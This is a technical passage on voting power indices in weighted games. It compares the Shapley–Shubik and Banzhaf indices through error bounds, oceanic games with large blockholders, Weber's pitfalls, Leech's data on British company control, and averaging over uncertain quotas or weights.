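The reason is that every winning coalition in these games includes at least three large voters, so dividing the prize equally among the five large voters guarantees each winning coalition 3/5 of it. With seven small voters, the lightest winning coalitions have 16 of 27 votes, slightly less than 3/5, so dividing the prize by vote share guarantees them less. With six or eight small voters, the lightest winning coalitions have 16 of 26 or 17 of 28 votes, slightly more than 3/5. The small voters receive nothing when there are seven of them, even though they are not dummies,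 because a coalition of three large voters and three small ones needs one more small voter to win.

### Can another index stay closer to vote share?

The values of some indices can serve as weights for the same game, with a suitable quota. One example is an index that averages all the weights representing a game. Such an index lies in the game's weight polytope, so Kurz's earlier limit on distances within the polytope, 4Δ / min(q, 1 − q), also applies to its total error.

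No index can do much better in general, because an index gives the same values to every set of weights that represents the same game. Suppose 100 voters have 1 per cent of the votes each, and any 51 of them can win. The same coalitions would win if 50 voters had 1.01 per cent each, the other 50 had 0.99 per cent each and the quota were 50.505 per cent. Since all 100 voters have the same role, an index that treats them equally gives each 1 per cent of the power in both cases. The index's total error in the second case is 0.01, about a quarter of the limit for the nucleolus.

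Some games can be represented by two sets of weights that are much further apart than these, and any index must differ from at least one of them by at least half that distance. Kurz uses this to show that, with enough voters, the total error for any largest share and any quota below 1 can be at least the smaller of 1/5 and a tenth of Δ/min(q, 1 − q). A better index can therefore reduce the constant in the error limit, but the limit will still depend on the largest share and the quota.

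Knowing only one of these two quantities is not enough, as with the width of a region. At any quota between one half and two thirds, a voter with two thirds of the votes is a dictator, just like a voter with all of them. Any index must give the same values in both cases, so its total error is at least 1/3 in one of them. Adding voters with no votes does not change this.

Kurz calculated how large the constant c must be for the total error of the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices to stay below cΔ/min(q, 1 − q) in every game with up to nine voters. He wrote each game with the smallest possible whole-number weights. The table also includes the Public Good index.

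| Voters | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Public Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 2.02 |

The Shapley–Shubik constants follow the formula (n − 2)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. In the worst case, one voter has half the votes, the other n − 1 have one vote each, and half the votes are enough to win. The large voter then has (n − 1)/n of the power. If this remains the worst case for more voters, the constant never exceeds 1 for the smallest whole-number weights. Choosing other weights for the same game can raise the constant by as much as 4, so Kurz conjectures a general limit of 5Δ/min(q, 1 − q) for the Shapley–Shubik index, which would give an explicit bound for Neyman's theorem.

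No constant works for the Banzhaf index, although its column does not look very different. In the companies with equal numbers of one-vote and two-vote holders, Δ tends to zero while the error stays above zero at any quota other than one half. The company with a single large holder rules out a constant at one half as well. Both failures develop only as the number of voters grows, so calculations for nine voters could not have revealed them.

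### How much power can large voters have?

The error bounds are least useful when some voters are large. Gafni and colleagues instead study how far the combined power of the large voters can differ from their combined vote share. They count a voter as small if it has one vote and as large if it has more. Their results hold for any number of voters and any quota, not just in the limit.

The combined power of the large voters, as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, is never more than twice their combined vote share, but it can come arbitrarily close to that limit. If one shareholder in a company has k votes, k − 1 others have one vote each and the quota is k, the large shareholder is a dictator. When k is large, that shareholder has all the power with barely more than half the votes.

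Under the Banzhaf index, the ratio of power to vote share has no such limit. The holder of 3,200 votes among 64,000 small holders has power equal to 21 times its vote share, and larger companies of the same kind can have arbitrarily high ratios.

Under either result, a large voter can still have less power than its share of the votes. For example, if one shareholder has k votes, k others have one vote each, and every decision must be unanimous, the large shareholder has half the votes but only 1/(k + 1) of the power.

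The limit of twice the vote share applies to the large voters as a group, not to each of them. Suppose three shareholders with k, 2 and 1 votes must all agree. Each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3, so if k is large, the index of the shareholder with two votes is many times its vote share. But when all weights are positive whole numbers, a voter's index cannot exceed its number of votes divided by the number of voters. For any fixed order of the other voters, voter i, who has wᵢ votes, can be inserted at n positions. The votes ahead of i add up to a different whole number at each position, and only wᵢ whole-number totals make i pivotal, so i is pivotal in at most wᵢ of the n positions.

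This also means that a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is at most its vote share times the average number of votes per voter. In the company with 64,001 holders, that average is 1.05, so the large holder's index is at most 1.05 times its vote share.

Gafni and his co-authors use these results to study voters who split their votes among false identities. If a large voter splits into one-vote identities and all the others have one vote each, everyone has equal power, so the identities' combined power equals the original voter's share of the votes. On the Shapley–Shubik index, splitting this way guarantees the voter at least half the power it could get from any other split or from staying whole. On the Banzhaf index, the holder of 3,200 votes would go from nearly all the power to 1/21 of the total.

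Splitting doesn't necessarily change which proposals pass, because the identities can still vote together. It matters when power determines how a prize is shared, for example if each identity can bargain separately for money or policy concessions.

When several large voters split, Gafni and colleagues conjecture that their combined Shapley–Shubik power can never fall by more than half. They tested this on more than 5.8 million games in which the large voters had fewer than 25 votes in total, as did the small voters. Across about 1.2 billion ways of splitting, the large voters' power before the split was never more than 1.96 times their power afterwards, and in most cases the two were nearly equal.

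## What happens when a few large holders face many tiny ones?

The limit theorems for vote share assume that every voter's share becomes small. In many companies, however, a few holders own blocks of 5, 20 or 40 per cent, while thousands of others own almost nothing each. Game theorists model this as an oceanic game, in which the blocks keep their sizes while the remaining shares are split among more and more holders with smaller and smaller stakes. In the limit, the small holders form a continuum, which Milnor and Shapley (1978) called the ocean in *Values of Large Games II* to suggest that they are unorganised. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025) applies the model to blockchains, where owners of digital coins combine their stakes into pools.

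In an oceanic game, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can differ widely. A holder of 20 per cent of the votes can have almost all the power on the Banzhaf index and a quarter of it on the Shapley–Shubik index.

### How much of the ocean joins?

Let r be the ocean's share of the votes and t the fraction of the ocean that supports a proposal. If the blocks in a coalition S also support it, the proposal has w(S) + rt votes. The two indices differ because they treat t differently.

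Under the Banzhaf index, every small holder tosses a coin. With k equal small holders, t averages one half and has a standard deviation of 1/(2√k). That is 5 percentage points with 100 small holders, half a point with 10,000 and a twentieth of a point with a million. In the limit almost exactly half the ocean joins, so it always supplies r/2 votes. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, studied this limit. The blocks' indices become those of a small game among the blocks alone, with a quota of:

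q − r/2

This holds as long as no coalition of blocks has exactly that many votes.

Under the Shapley–Shubik index, voters join in random order. We can produce such an order by giving each voter a random arrival time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When a block arrives at time t, almost exactly a fraction t of the small holders have already joined, and each of the other blocks has joined with probability t. The block is therefore as likely to arrive when about 5 per cent of the small holders have joined as when about half of them have.

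Shapiro and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games, I*, proved that the blocks' Shapley–Shubik indices converge as the largest of the small holdings shrinks to zero. With m blocks, the limit for block i is:

Shapley–Shubik index of i = sum over S of ∫ tˢ(1 − t)ᵐ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dt

Here S ranges over the coalitions of the other blocks, and s is the number of blocks in S. Each integral covers the values of t for which i is pivotal, namely those with q − wᵢ ≤ w(S) + rt < q. This is the usual pivotal window, with the ocean's votes added to the coalition's total.

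### One block against the ocean

Suppose a single block has a share w, less than one half, and the company decides by simple majority. The ocean holds 1 − w, so the block is pivotal when:

1/2 − w ≤ (1 − w)t < 1/2

The values of t that satisfy this form an interval of width w/(1 − w) centred on one half. For a 20 per cent holder, the interval runs from 0.375 to 0.625.

If t is uniform, the block's chance of being pivotal is the width of the interval, so its Shapley–Shubik index tends to w/(1 − w), which is 1/4 for a 20 per cent holder. If t is almost exactly one half, it always falls inside the interval, and the block's absolute Banzhaf index tends to 1. The normalised index also tends to 1, because a small holder is pivotal only when t is close to one end of the interval. The probability of this falls so fast as the ocean grows that its sum over all the small holders tends to zero.

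Petróczy calculates both indices for a 20 per cent holder when equal small voters share the other 80 per cent.

| Small voters | Normalised Banzhaf index of the 20% holder | Shapley–Shubik index of the 20% holder |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.67% | 25.49% |
| 100 | 74.40% | 24.75% |
| 150 | 91.11% | 24.50% |
| 200 | 97.74% | 24.88% |
| 250 | 99.59% | 25.10% |
| 300 | 99.89% | 24.92% |

The Shapley–Shubik index varies slightly around 25 per cent because positions in an order are whole numbers. With 50 small voters, the block is pivotal in 13 of its 51 possible positions, and with 100, in 25 of 101.

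Much of the rise in the Banzhaf column comes from normalising. Even with 50 small voters, the large holder is pivotal about 94 per cent of the time. Each small voter is pivotal only about 2 per cent of the time, but their indices add to slightly more than one, so the large holder gets less than half the total.

The Shapley–Shubik limit depends heavily on the block's size. It is 11 per cent for a block with 10 per cent of the votes, 43 per cent for a block with 30 per cent and 96 per cent for a block with 49 per cent. The limit is always less than twice the block's vote share, consistent with the bound Gafni and colleagues prove for large voters in general. The Banzhaf limit is 100 per cent for a block of any size. For example, if 90,000 equal small holders owned 99 per cent of a company, the holder of the last 1 per cent would be pivotal more than 99 per cent of the time.

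### Three blocks and a quota of 55

With several blocks, the Banzhaf limit can also jump when a block's size changes slightly. Weber gives an example with a quota of 55 per cent. Block A has 40 + ε per cent of the votes, B has 30 and C has 20. The ocean has the remaining 10 − ε, where ε is small and can be positive, negative or zero.

Only one combination of blocks depends on the ocean. A wins with either B or C, whatever the small holders do. No block can win alone, even with the whole ocean behind it. B and C together have 50 per cent, so they need 5 more from the ocean, which means that t must be at least:

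t* = 5/(10 − ε)

When ε is zero, t* is exactly one half, which is also the fraction of the ocean that joins under the Banzhaf index.

If ε is slightly positive, t* is above one half. B and C can then no longer win with half the ocean, so every winning coalition must include A. The blocks are in the same position as the shareholders in [3; 2, 1, 1]. The absolute Banzhaf indices are 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, and the normalised indices are 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. If ε is slightly negative, any two blocks can win with half the ocean, so each block has an absolute index of 1/2 and a normalised index of 1/3.

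If ε is zero, the proposal that B and C support wins about half the time. The blocks' absolute indices are then midway between the other two cases, at 5/8, 3/8 and 3/8. But the small holders now matter too. One of them is pivotal if B and C vote yes, A votes no and the rest of the ocean splits as evenly as possible. For k small holders, the probability is about:

(1/8) × √(2/(πk))

The small holders' combined index is k times the index of one small holder, and it grows in proportion to √k. The three blocks' indices add up to 11/8, so as k increases, the small holders' share of the total approaches 1 and each block's normalised index tends to 0.

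The small holders' combined share of the normalised power approaches its limit slowly. It is about 42 per cent with 100 small holders, 88 per cent with 10,000 and 99 per cent with a million. For any finite number of small holders, A's power dips over a narrow range of vote shares rather than at a single point. With 10,000 of them, A's normalised index is about 33 per cent when it holds 39.5 per cent of the votes, 7 per cent at 39.9, 5.5 per cent at 40, 10 per cent at 40.1 and 60 per cent at 40.5.

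Weber calls such points pitfalls. At the lowest point of this one, A can raise its normalised index from 0 to 1/3 by giving up a few votes. The same change lowers A's absolute index from 5/8 to 1/2, so normalising again reverses the result.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, add up the cases in which each voter is pivotal. If A arrives at time t, it is pivotal in three situations:

- B has joined and C has not, with probability t(1 − t).
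- C has joined and B has not, with the same probability.
- Both have joined, with probability t², but t is still below t*.

Averaging over t gives 1/6 for each of the first two and t*³/3 for the third. A's index is therefore 1/3 + t*³/3, which is 3/8 when t* = 1/2.

B is pivotal if A has joined and C has not, which contributes 1/6 to B's index. B is also pivotal if C has joined, A has not and t is at least t*, which adds 1/12 when t* is 1/2. B's index is therefore 1/4, and C's is the same by symmetry. The ocean has the remaining 1/8. This equals t*²(1 − t*), the probability that B and C have joined and A has not when the ocean's votes bring them up to the quota.

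| A's stake | Ocean's stake | Normalised Banzhaf limit: A, B, C, ocean | Shapley–Shubik limit: A, B, C, ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.346, 0.290, 0.290, 0.074 |
| 39 | 11 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.365, 0.261, 0.261, 0.113 |
| 40 | 10 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.375, 0.250, 0.250, 0.125 |
| 41 | 9 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0 | 0.390, 0.236, 0.236, 0.137 |
| 45 | 5 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167, 0 |

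The threshold at which B and C can win without A still exists under the Shapley–Shubik index, but it depends on t. The index averages over all values of t, which spreads the change over A's whole range from 35 to 45 per cent. Near 40 per cent, each extra point of votes gives A about 1.25 points of power.

The ocean's combined power rises from 0.113 to 0.137 as its stake shrinks from 11 per cent to 9. This does not contradict the rule that a voter cannot gain power by giving votes away, because the rule applies to a single voter and the ocean consists of thousands.

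### Is the jump a reason to reject the Banzhaf index?

Weber considers a family of indices in which voter i imagines the other voters at positions drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then chooses its own position by some rule. Voter i joins the coalition formed by the voters ahead of it. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, i's position is drawn in the same way as everyone else's. Under the Banzhaf index, i always places itself at one half.

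The voters cannot all be in the middle of one another, so Weber regards their expectations as inconsistent. Each small holder thinks itself more likely to be pivotal than any other small holder when ε is zero, and less likely when it is not. After normalisation, this collective optimism or pessimism determines the blocks' shares of power. Weber therefore rejects every member of the family except the Shapley–Shubik index.

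The charge of inconsistency depends on how he describes the index. If every voter tosses a coin, the voters don't have to be put in order, and a single set of probabilities covers them all. Their chances of being pivotal add up to the average number of pivotal voters, which need not be one because several voters, or none, can be pivotal in the same vote.

The normalised index can mislead when there are many small holders. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and A holds exactly 40 per cent, and call a voter pivotal if changing its vote would change the result. In 99.8 per cent of votes, no small holder is pivotal. In the other 0.2 per cent, the supporters are exactly at the quota or one small holding short of it, and about 5,000 small holders are pivotal at once. The average is therefore ten pivotal small holders per vote, compared with 1.4 pivotal blocks. As a result, the normalised index assigns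 88 per cent of the power to the small holders together, although A is pivotal in 62 per cent of votes and any particular small holder in only 0.1 per cent.

Weber's example is a strong argument against the normalised index, whose total here depends on rare events in which thousands of voters are pivotal together. It is a weaker argument against the absolute index. Weber's first limit theorem implies that the absolute index has no pitfall, since each block's value at the critical point, before normalising, is the average of its values on either side.

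But the absolute index still jumps. As A passes 40 per cent, its index goes from 1/2 to 3/4, with 5/8 in between, even if its stake changes by only a thousandth of a point. Thousands of small holders could fill the gaps between the blocks' totals if their coin tosses didn't always cancel out.

Continuity is not enough to single out the Shapley–Shubik index either. Weber links a pitfall to how the rule for choosing a position behaves near a critical value of t. If i draws its position from a distribution with a bounded density, however much it favours the middle, the blocks' normalised values do not collapse. For example, if the density rose in a straight line from 0 at both ends to a peak of 2 at one half, the ocean's combined value in Weber's company would be 2 × 1/8, or 1/4. His case against such alternatives rests on the requirement that the voters' probabilities add up to one, and the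 jump does not strengthen that case.

### Control of British companies

In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech (2002) reaches the opposite conclusion from Weber. He compared the indices with outside evidence on who controls companies, using shareholdings from 1985 or 1986 in 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder. His data included every holding above 0.25 per cent, but the sizes of the smaller holdings were unknown. He therefore calculated each index twice, first assuming that the remaining shares were in holdings of about 0.25 per cent and then assuming that they formed an ocean.

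In these companies, the largest holder's Shapley–Shubik index is never far above its vote share unless that share is close to a majority. The Banzhaf index varies much more. The ranges in the table come from Leech's two assumptions about the unknown shares.

| Company | Two largest stakes (%) | Shapley–Shubik index of largest holder | Normalised Banzhaf index of largest holder |
|---|---|---|---|
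| Sun Life | 22.2 and 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Liberty | 22.63 and 22.57 | 0.25 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Securicor | 31.6 and 7.3 | 0.45 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Bulgin | 31.0 and 22.2 | 0.36 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Ropner | 41.0 and 6.0 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Sun Life is close to the single-block model, since 0.222/0.778 is 0.285. Liberty's largest holder has a similar stake but faces a rival of almost the same size. Leech argues that this rival should make a large difference to the holder's power. It does on the Banzhaf index, but the Shapley–Shubik index falls only from 0.28 for Sun Life to 0.25 for Liberty.

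Leech decides what the indices ought to be partly by relying on Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's 1932 study of control in large American corporations. Berle and Means used proxy contests, press reports and stockbrokers' opinions to put the dividing line for working control at about 20 per cent of the votes. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules defined a controlling shareholder as one with at least 30 per cent. Leech's criteria, based on these figures, are that the largest holder's index should almost always be close to 1 when the holder's stake is above 30 per cent, often when it is between 20 and 30, sometimes between 15 and 20, and virtually never below 15.

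| Largest stake | Companies | Shapley–Shubik above 0.9 | Normalised Banzhaf above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 3 or 4 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0 | 14 or 15 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0 | 7 to 14 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

Leech rejects the Shapley–Shubik index on this evidence and finds nothing against the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index does fit his criteria much better, but not as well as he suggests. His criterion for holders above 30 per cent is "almost always", but the index exceeds 0.9 in only about two thirds of the 49 companies with such a holder. Between 20 and 30 per cent the criterion is "often", but the index exceeds 0.9 in at most one company in six. Rival blocks explain many of these cases, but the rules of thumb behind the criteria don't specify how large a rival has to be.

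Berle and Means counted a holder as being in working control if it could attract enough proxies from scattered owners to reach a majority. Small holders who give their proxies to the largest holder are following it rather than voting independently at random, so the evidence on control may not measure the power a large holder has when small holders do vote that way.

Many small holders do not vote at all. Leech himself mentions that company meetings are often poorly attended. If only a fraction v of the ocean votes, and a majority of the votes cast is enough, a single block's Shapley–Shubik index becomes:

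w / (v(1 − w)), or 1 if this is larger than 1

A 20 per cent holder then has an index of 1/4 if everyone votes, 1/2 if half the ocean votes and 1 if only a quarter does. The control that Berle and Means observed is therefore compatible with the Shapley–Shubik index if only votes actually cast are counted. Leech's calculations assume that all shareholders vote.

At a simple majority, the Banzhaf limit can also exaggerate a narrow lead. Suppose two blocks hold 31 and 29 per cent of the votes and an ocean of tiny holders has the other 40. The ocean supplies 20 points of support on average, so a motion gets 51 per cent if only the first block backs it and 49 per cent if only the second does. In the limit, the first block therefore has all the power. With 10,000 equal small holders, the standard deviation of the ocean's total is 0.2 per cent of the company's votes, so the first block's one-point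 margin is five standard deviations. The Shapley–Shubik indices are 0.28 for the first block, 0.23 for the second and 0.50 for the ocean, which seems to describe a contest between near-equals more sensibly.

If each block has exactly 30 per cent, the company is at a pitfall and both blocks' normalised Banzhaf indices tend to zero. Leech notes that pitfalls do not arise in the companies he studies, where the quota is half the votes. They would arise if some of the blocks could exactly balance the others. Liberty's two largest holders are within 0.06 points of each other, but it has other sizeable holders, so the vote is not simply a contest between those two.

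Evidence from share prices favours the oceanic Shapley–Shubik model in a different setting. When a company has classes of shares with different numbers of votes, the price difference between them partly reflects the value of a vote. Rydqvist (1987), in *The pricing of shares with different voting power*, used these differences to test the theory of oceanic games. He found that in a competitive market for corporate control, all shareholders have some power, even very small ones, though not equal power. A share's price depends on whether it belongs to a large block.

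The single-block formula produces the same pattern. The block has w/(1 − w) of the power and the ocean has the rest, so a vote inside the block has (1 − w)/(1 − 2w) times as much power as a vote outside it. This ratio is 4/3 for a 20 per cent block and 3 for a 40 per cent block. In the Banzhaf limit, votes outside the block would have no share of the power.

Rydqvist's results and Leech's need not conflict. Bidders for control compete for benefits the winner can keep, and a small holder's vote is worth buying if it helps them win. Leech assumes that good corporate governance prevents a powerful holder from taking private benefits, so he asks who can decide the company's policy. Even so, the share prices show that the ocean of small holders is not powerless in every sense.

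### Independent or shared opinions

The mathematician Philip Straffin proposed choosing between the indices by asking how voters' opinions are related. If all voters share the same random probability of supporting a proposal, an assumption Straffin calls homogeneity, the result is the Shapley–Shubik index. Napel notes that the result is the absolute Banzhaf index if each voter's probability is instead drawn separately, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Straffin calls this assumption independence.

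Leech (1990), in *Power indices and probabilistic voting assumptions*, shows that the Banzhaf index requires only that voters' probabilities be drawn independently from distributions with a mean of one half. The distributions can otherwise take any form and differ between voters. The Shapley–Shubik index requires all voters to share one probability drawn from the uniform distribution.

The Banzhaf index assumes that holders vote independently, which is a strong assumption in an ocean of small holders. That makes it less clearly the safer choice than it looks from the above. Differences between individual small holders cancel out, but an influence they all share can move t a long way. With 10,000 independent small holders, t has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If a piece of news makes each of them five points more likely to vote yes, t moves by ten standard deviations.

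The two indices are the ends of a scale. Suppose the small holders share a probability p of voting yes, drawn uniformly for each proposal from a range around one half. Under simple majority, a single block's chance of being pivotal is then the fraction of that range that lies in the interval, of width w/(1 − w), where its vote decides the outcome.

| Block's share | p always 50% (Banzhaf) | p from 40% to 60% | p from 25% to 75% | p from 0 to 100% (Shapley–Shubik) |
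|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If the small holders' support usually stays between 40 and 60 per cent, a 20 per cent holder without rivals is as powerful as Leech maintains, but a 5 per cent holder is much less powerful than the Banzhaf limit implies. If support varies more widely, even the 20 per cent holder often cannot change the result, because the small holders' votes have already decided it. Under Straffin's criterion, part of the dispute therefore depends on how much small holders' support varies between proposals, which voting records could show. The criterion does not settle whether power means influence over decisions or a share of a prize, and Rydqvist's and Leech's evidence differs on this.

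The blocks and the ocean can follow different voting assumptions, since small holders may react to the same news while each block decides independently. In Weber's company, suppose that A, B and C each vote yes independently with probability 1/2, while the small holders share a probability p of voting yes, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A is pivotal if exactly one of B and C votes yes, which has probability 1/2. A is also pivotal if both vote yes and t is below t*, which adds t*/4.

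At ε = 0, the chances of being pivotal are 5/8 for A and 3/8 each for B and C, the same as under the absolute Banzhaf index. But A's chance now rises smoothly, from 0.61 when it holds 39 per cent to 0.64 when it holds 41. The small holders' chances add up to 1/8, however many of them there are, so the blocks have eleven twelfths of the power after normalising, instead of none. The jump and the pitfall disappear when the small holders share a source of opinion, even though the blocks still vote independently and the probabilities add up to 3/2.

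## Can uncertainty, a better quota or a graded decision bring power into line with weight?

Power can change smoothly with weight when small holders' opinions have a shared source, or when power is averaged over quotas or weights that nobody knows yet. A body can also choose the quota at which power is closest to weight, or replace yes-or-no votes with a decision on a scale.

### When the quota is uncertain

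If the weights are fixed and the quota is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the total weight, each voter's expected Shapley–Shubik index is exactly its share of that total, even if there are only a few voters and some of them are large.

To prove this, put the voters in any order and let S be the voters ahead of i. Voter i is pivotal when S falls short of the quota but S and i together reach it, which Filmus and colleagues write as an interval for the quota:

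w(S) < q ≤ w(S) + wᵢ

The interval has length wᵢ and lies between 0 and W, so the quota falls in it with probability wᵢ/W. This probability is the same in every order, so the expected index, which is the average over all orders, is also wᵢ/W.

If the voters' weights are laid end to end on a line from 0 to the total weight W, the pivotal voter is the one whose stretch contains the quota. A random quota is more likely to fall in a longer stretch, so a heavier voter is more likely to be pivotal.

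In the company where A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 shares, the Shapley–Shubik indices at each whole-number quota are:

| Quota | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2–49 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 50–51 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 52–99 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The indices average exactly 50, 49 and 1 per cent over the 100 quotas, but C's index is zero at 96 of them and at least 1/6 at the other four.

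The result does not depend on including quotas below half, which are unusual. Quotas of q and W − q produce dual games, apart from ties, and dual games have the same power indices, so averaging over quotas between W/2 and W gives the same result as averaging over all quotas.

The proof also works for the absolute Banzhaf index, because voter i's probability of being pivotal is wᵢ/W for every coalition S, however likely S is. In the company where shareholders A to F hold 147, 87, 57, 37, 22 and 10 of 360 shares, F is a dummy at 62 of the 180 quotas from 181 to 360, but its average absolute Banzhaf index over all 180 is exactly 10/360. The normalised index does not average to a voter's share of the weight, because the total it divides by changes with the quota. In the company with three shareholders, the normalised index averages 49.9, 49.1 and 1.07 per cent.

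The range of possible quotas has to be wide for average power to match weight. If the three shareholders know only that their quota will be between 52 and 66, C is a dummy at every possible quota, so its average power is zero. Even an average over the full range does not show how far power may be from weight at the quota a body eventually adopts. Oren and colleagues cite work by Yair Zick that bounds the variance of the Shapley–Shubik index when the quota is random.

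### When the weights are uncertain

A company's founders usually set the quota before they know who will own the shares. Boratyn and colleagues therefore calculate average power over all divisions of the votes, treating each as equally likely.

For a single division, power changes erratically with the quota. In the company with six shareholders, F's absolute Banzhaf index is 0 at a quota of 203, 3/32 at 207 and 0 again at 217. The average over all divisions changes smoothly, because it weights a voter's power in each possible game by the fraction of divisions that produce that game, and these fractions change gradually with the quota. Boratyn and her co-authors prove that the average for n voters follows polynomials of degree at most n − 1, joined end to end.

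For three voters, their probabilities for each kind of game give the following average values of the normalised Banzhaf index, in per cent:

| Quota | Largest voter | Middle voter | Smallest voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 83.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 76.9 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| 66⅔% | 70.0 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| 75% | 60.2 | 34.0 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 43.6 | 39.4 | 16.9 |
| 100% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| *Average vote share* | *61.1* | *27.8* | *11.1* |

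As the quota rises, the largest voter's average power falls steadily. The middle voter's rises to a peak of 39.7 per cent at a quota of about 87 per cent, then falls. The smallest voter's rises slightly to a peak of 8.9 per cent at a quota of 55.6 per cent, falls to a low of 5.6 per cent at 72.2 per cent, then rises again. (Boratyn and her co-authors give these two quotas but swap the peak and the low.) Their simulations with six and nine voters showed a similar pattern, and they conjecture that the average power of the k-th largest voter always has k − 1 turning points.

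No single quota makes average power equal average vote share for all three voters. The two are equal at a quota of about 74 per cent for the largest voter, 70 per cent for the middle voter and 85 per cent for the smallest.

These averages combine companies with very different distributions of power. Just above a quota of 50 per cent, the largest of three shareholders has all the power in three quarters of the possible divisions of shares, and a third of it, the same as each of the others, in the rest. Its average is 83.3 per cent, a share of power that it does not have in any actual company.

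Nor does uncertainty about the other voters' weights remove every jump. Suppose A knows its own share a, the other two shareholders divide the rest at random, and a simple majority decides. If a is below one half, A has power only when neither of the others has a majority, so its expected Shapley–Shubik index is:

a / (3(1 − a))

A's average power rises smoothly from 0 towards 1/3 as its share, a, approaches one half, then jumps to 1 when A gains a majority. Averaging over the other shareholders' holdings cannot smooth this jump, because it occurs at the same point however those holdings are divided.

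### The largest and smallest of many voters

With many voters, average power can be much closer to vote share. Filmus and his co-authors study voters whose weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and calculate the expected Shapley–Shubik indices of the largest and smallest voters.

Their method follows the running total as the voters join in random order. When the largest voter joins, it is pivotal if the total so far is in its window just below the quota. The number of running totals that fall in the window is about the window's width divided by the average weight of the other voters. The largest of n voters is equally likely to join after any of these totals, so for distributions with a maximum weight:

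expected index of the largest voter ≈ maximum weight / (n × average weight)

Using the minimum weight in the same formula gives the smallest voter's expected index. If 100 shareholders' holdings are spread evenly between 100 and 300 shares, the average is 200. The largest shareholder then has an expected index of about 1.5 per cent and the smallest about 0.5 per cent, the same three-to-one ratio as their holdings.

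If weights can be as small as zero, the smallest voter's index shrinks faster. With n voters whose weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest voter's expected index is about 2/n and the smallest voter's is about 2/n². For 20 voters, these are roughly 10 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Both results hold over a wide range of quotas, except those near zero or the total weight.

### Nearly equal weights

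One might expect averages to be smoothest when the voters are almost identical, but the opposite can be true. As Oren and colleagues found, the quota can still matter a great deal when random voting gives parties very similar weights. A simple example, from Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues, in *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*, has 300 voters and three parties with about 100 votes each. If the parties have 101, 100 and 99 votes, the Shapley–Shubik indices at majority quotas are:

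| Quota | Party with 101 votes | Party with 100 votes | Party with 99 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151–199 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 200 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 201 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 202–300 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The largest party's average power over these 150 quotas is exactly 101/300, and the smallest party's is exactly 99/300. The difference comes entirely from the quotas of 200 and 201.

If the election is repeated at random, each party's total typically varies by about eight votes, so any two parties together still have fairly close to 200. The effect is therefore mostly limited to quotas near 200. A quota of 160 almost always gives the parties equal power, but a quota of 200 usually does not.

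The weights in the continuous model vary much more relative to their average. After a few voters have joined, the running total could be almost anywhere, so there are no gaps for the quota to fall in. Uncertainty therefore brings power into line with weight only if it is large enough to cover the gaps between coalitions' totals.

### The best fixed quota

A body whose weights are already known can look for the quota at which power is closest to vote share. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, give a simple estimate for the normalised Banzhaf index:

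best quota ≈ ½ × (1 + √(sum of wᵢ²))

Here each wᵢ is a vote share. Two later papers misprint the formula. Petróczy leaves out the squares, which would make the best quota 100 per cent in every body, since vote shares add to one. Boratyn and her co-authors replace the square root with the reciprocal of the sum of squares, which gives a quota above 100 per cent whenever at least two voters have votes. Petróczy's numerical result agrees with the correct formula.

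The formula sets the quota one standard deviation above the average total weight of a random coalition. The average is one half, and the standard deviation is σ = ½ √(sum of wᵢ²). Słomczyński and Życzkowski credit Marc Feix and colleagues with this idea.

To see why this works, let d be the distance of the quota above one half. If power were exactly proportional to weight, voter i's absolute Banzhaf index would be wᵢ times a height h that was the same for everyone. Two corrections depend on the size of the voter. A larger voter faces a narrower bell curve, because fewer votes are left among the others. It also has a wider window, over which the curve bends more. Combining the two gives approximately:

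absolute Banzhaf index of i ≈ wᵢ × h × [1 + (1 − d²/σ²) × wᵢ²/(12σ²)]

At a quota of one half, d is zero and the term in square brackets is greater for larger voters, so they have more than their share of the power. When d is greater than σ, larger voters have less than their share. When d equals σ, the correction is zero for every voter.

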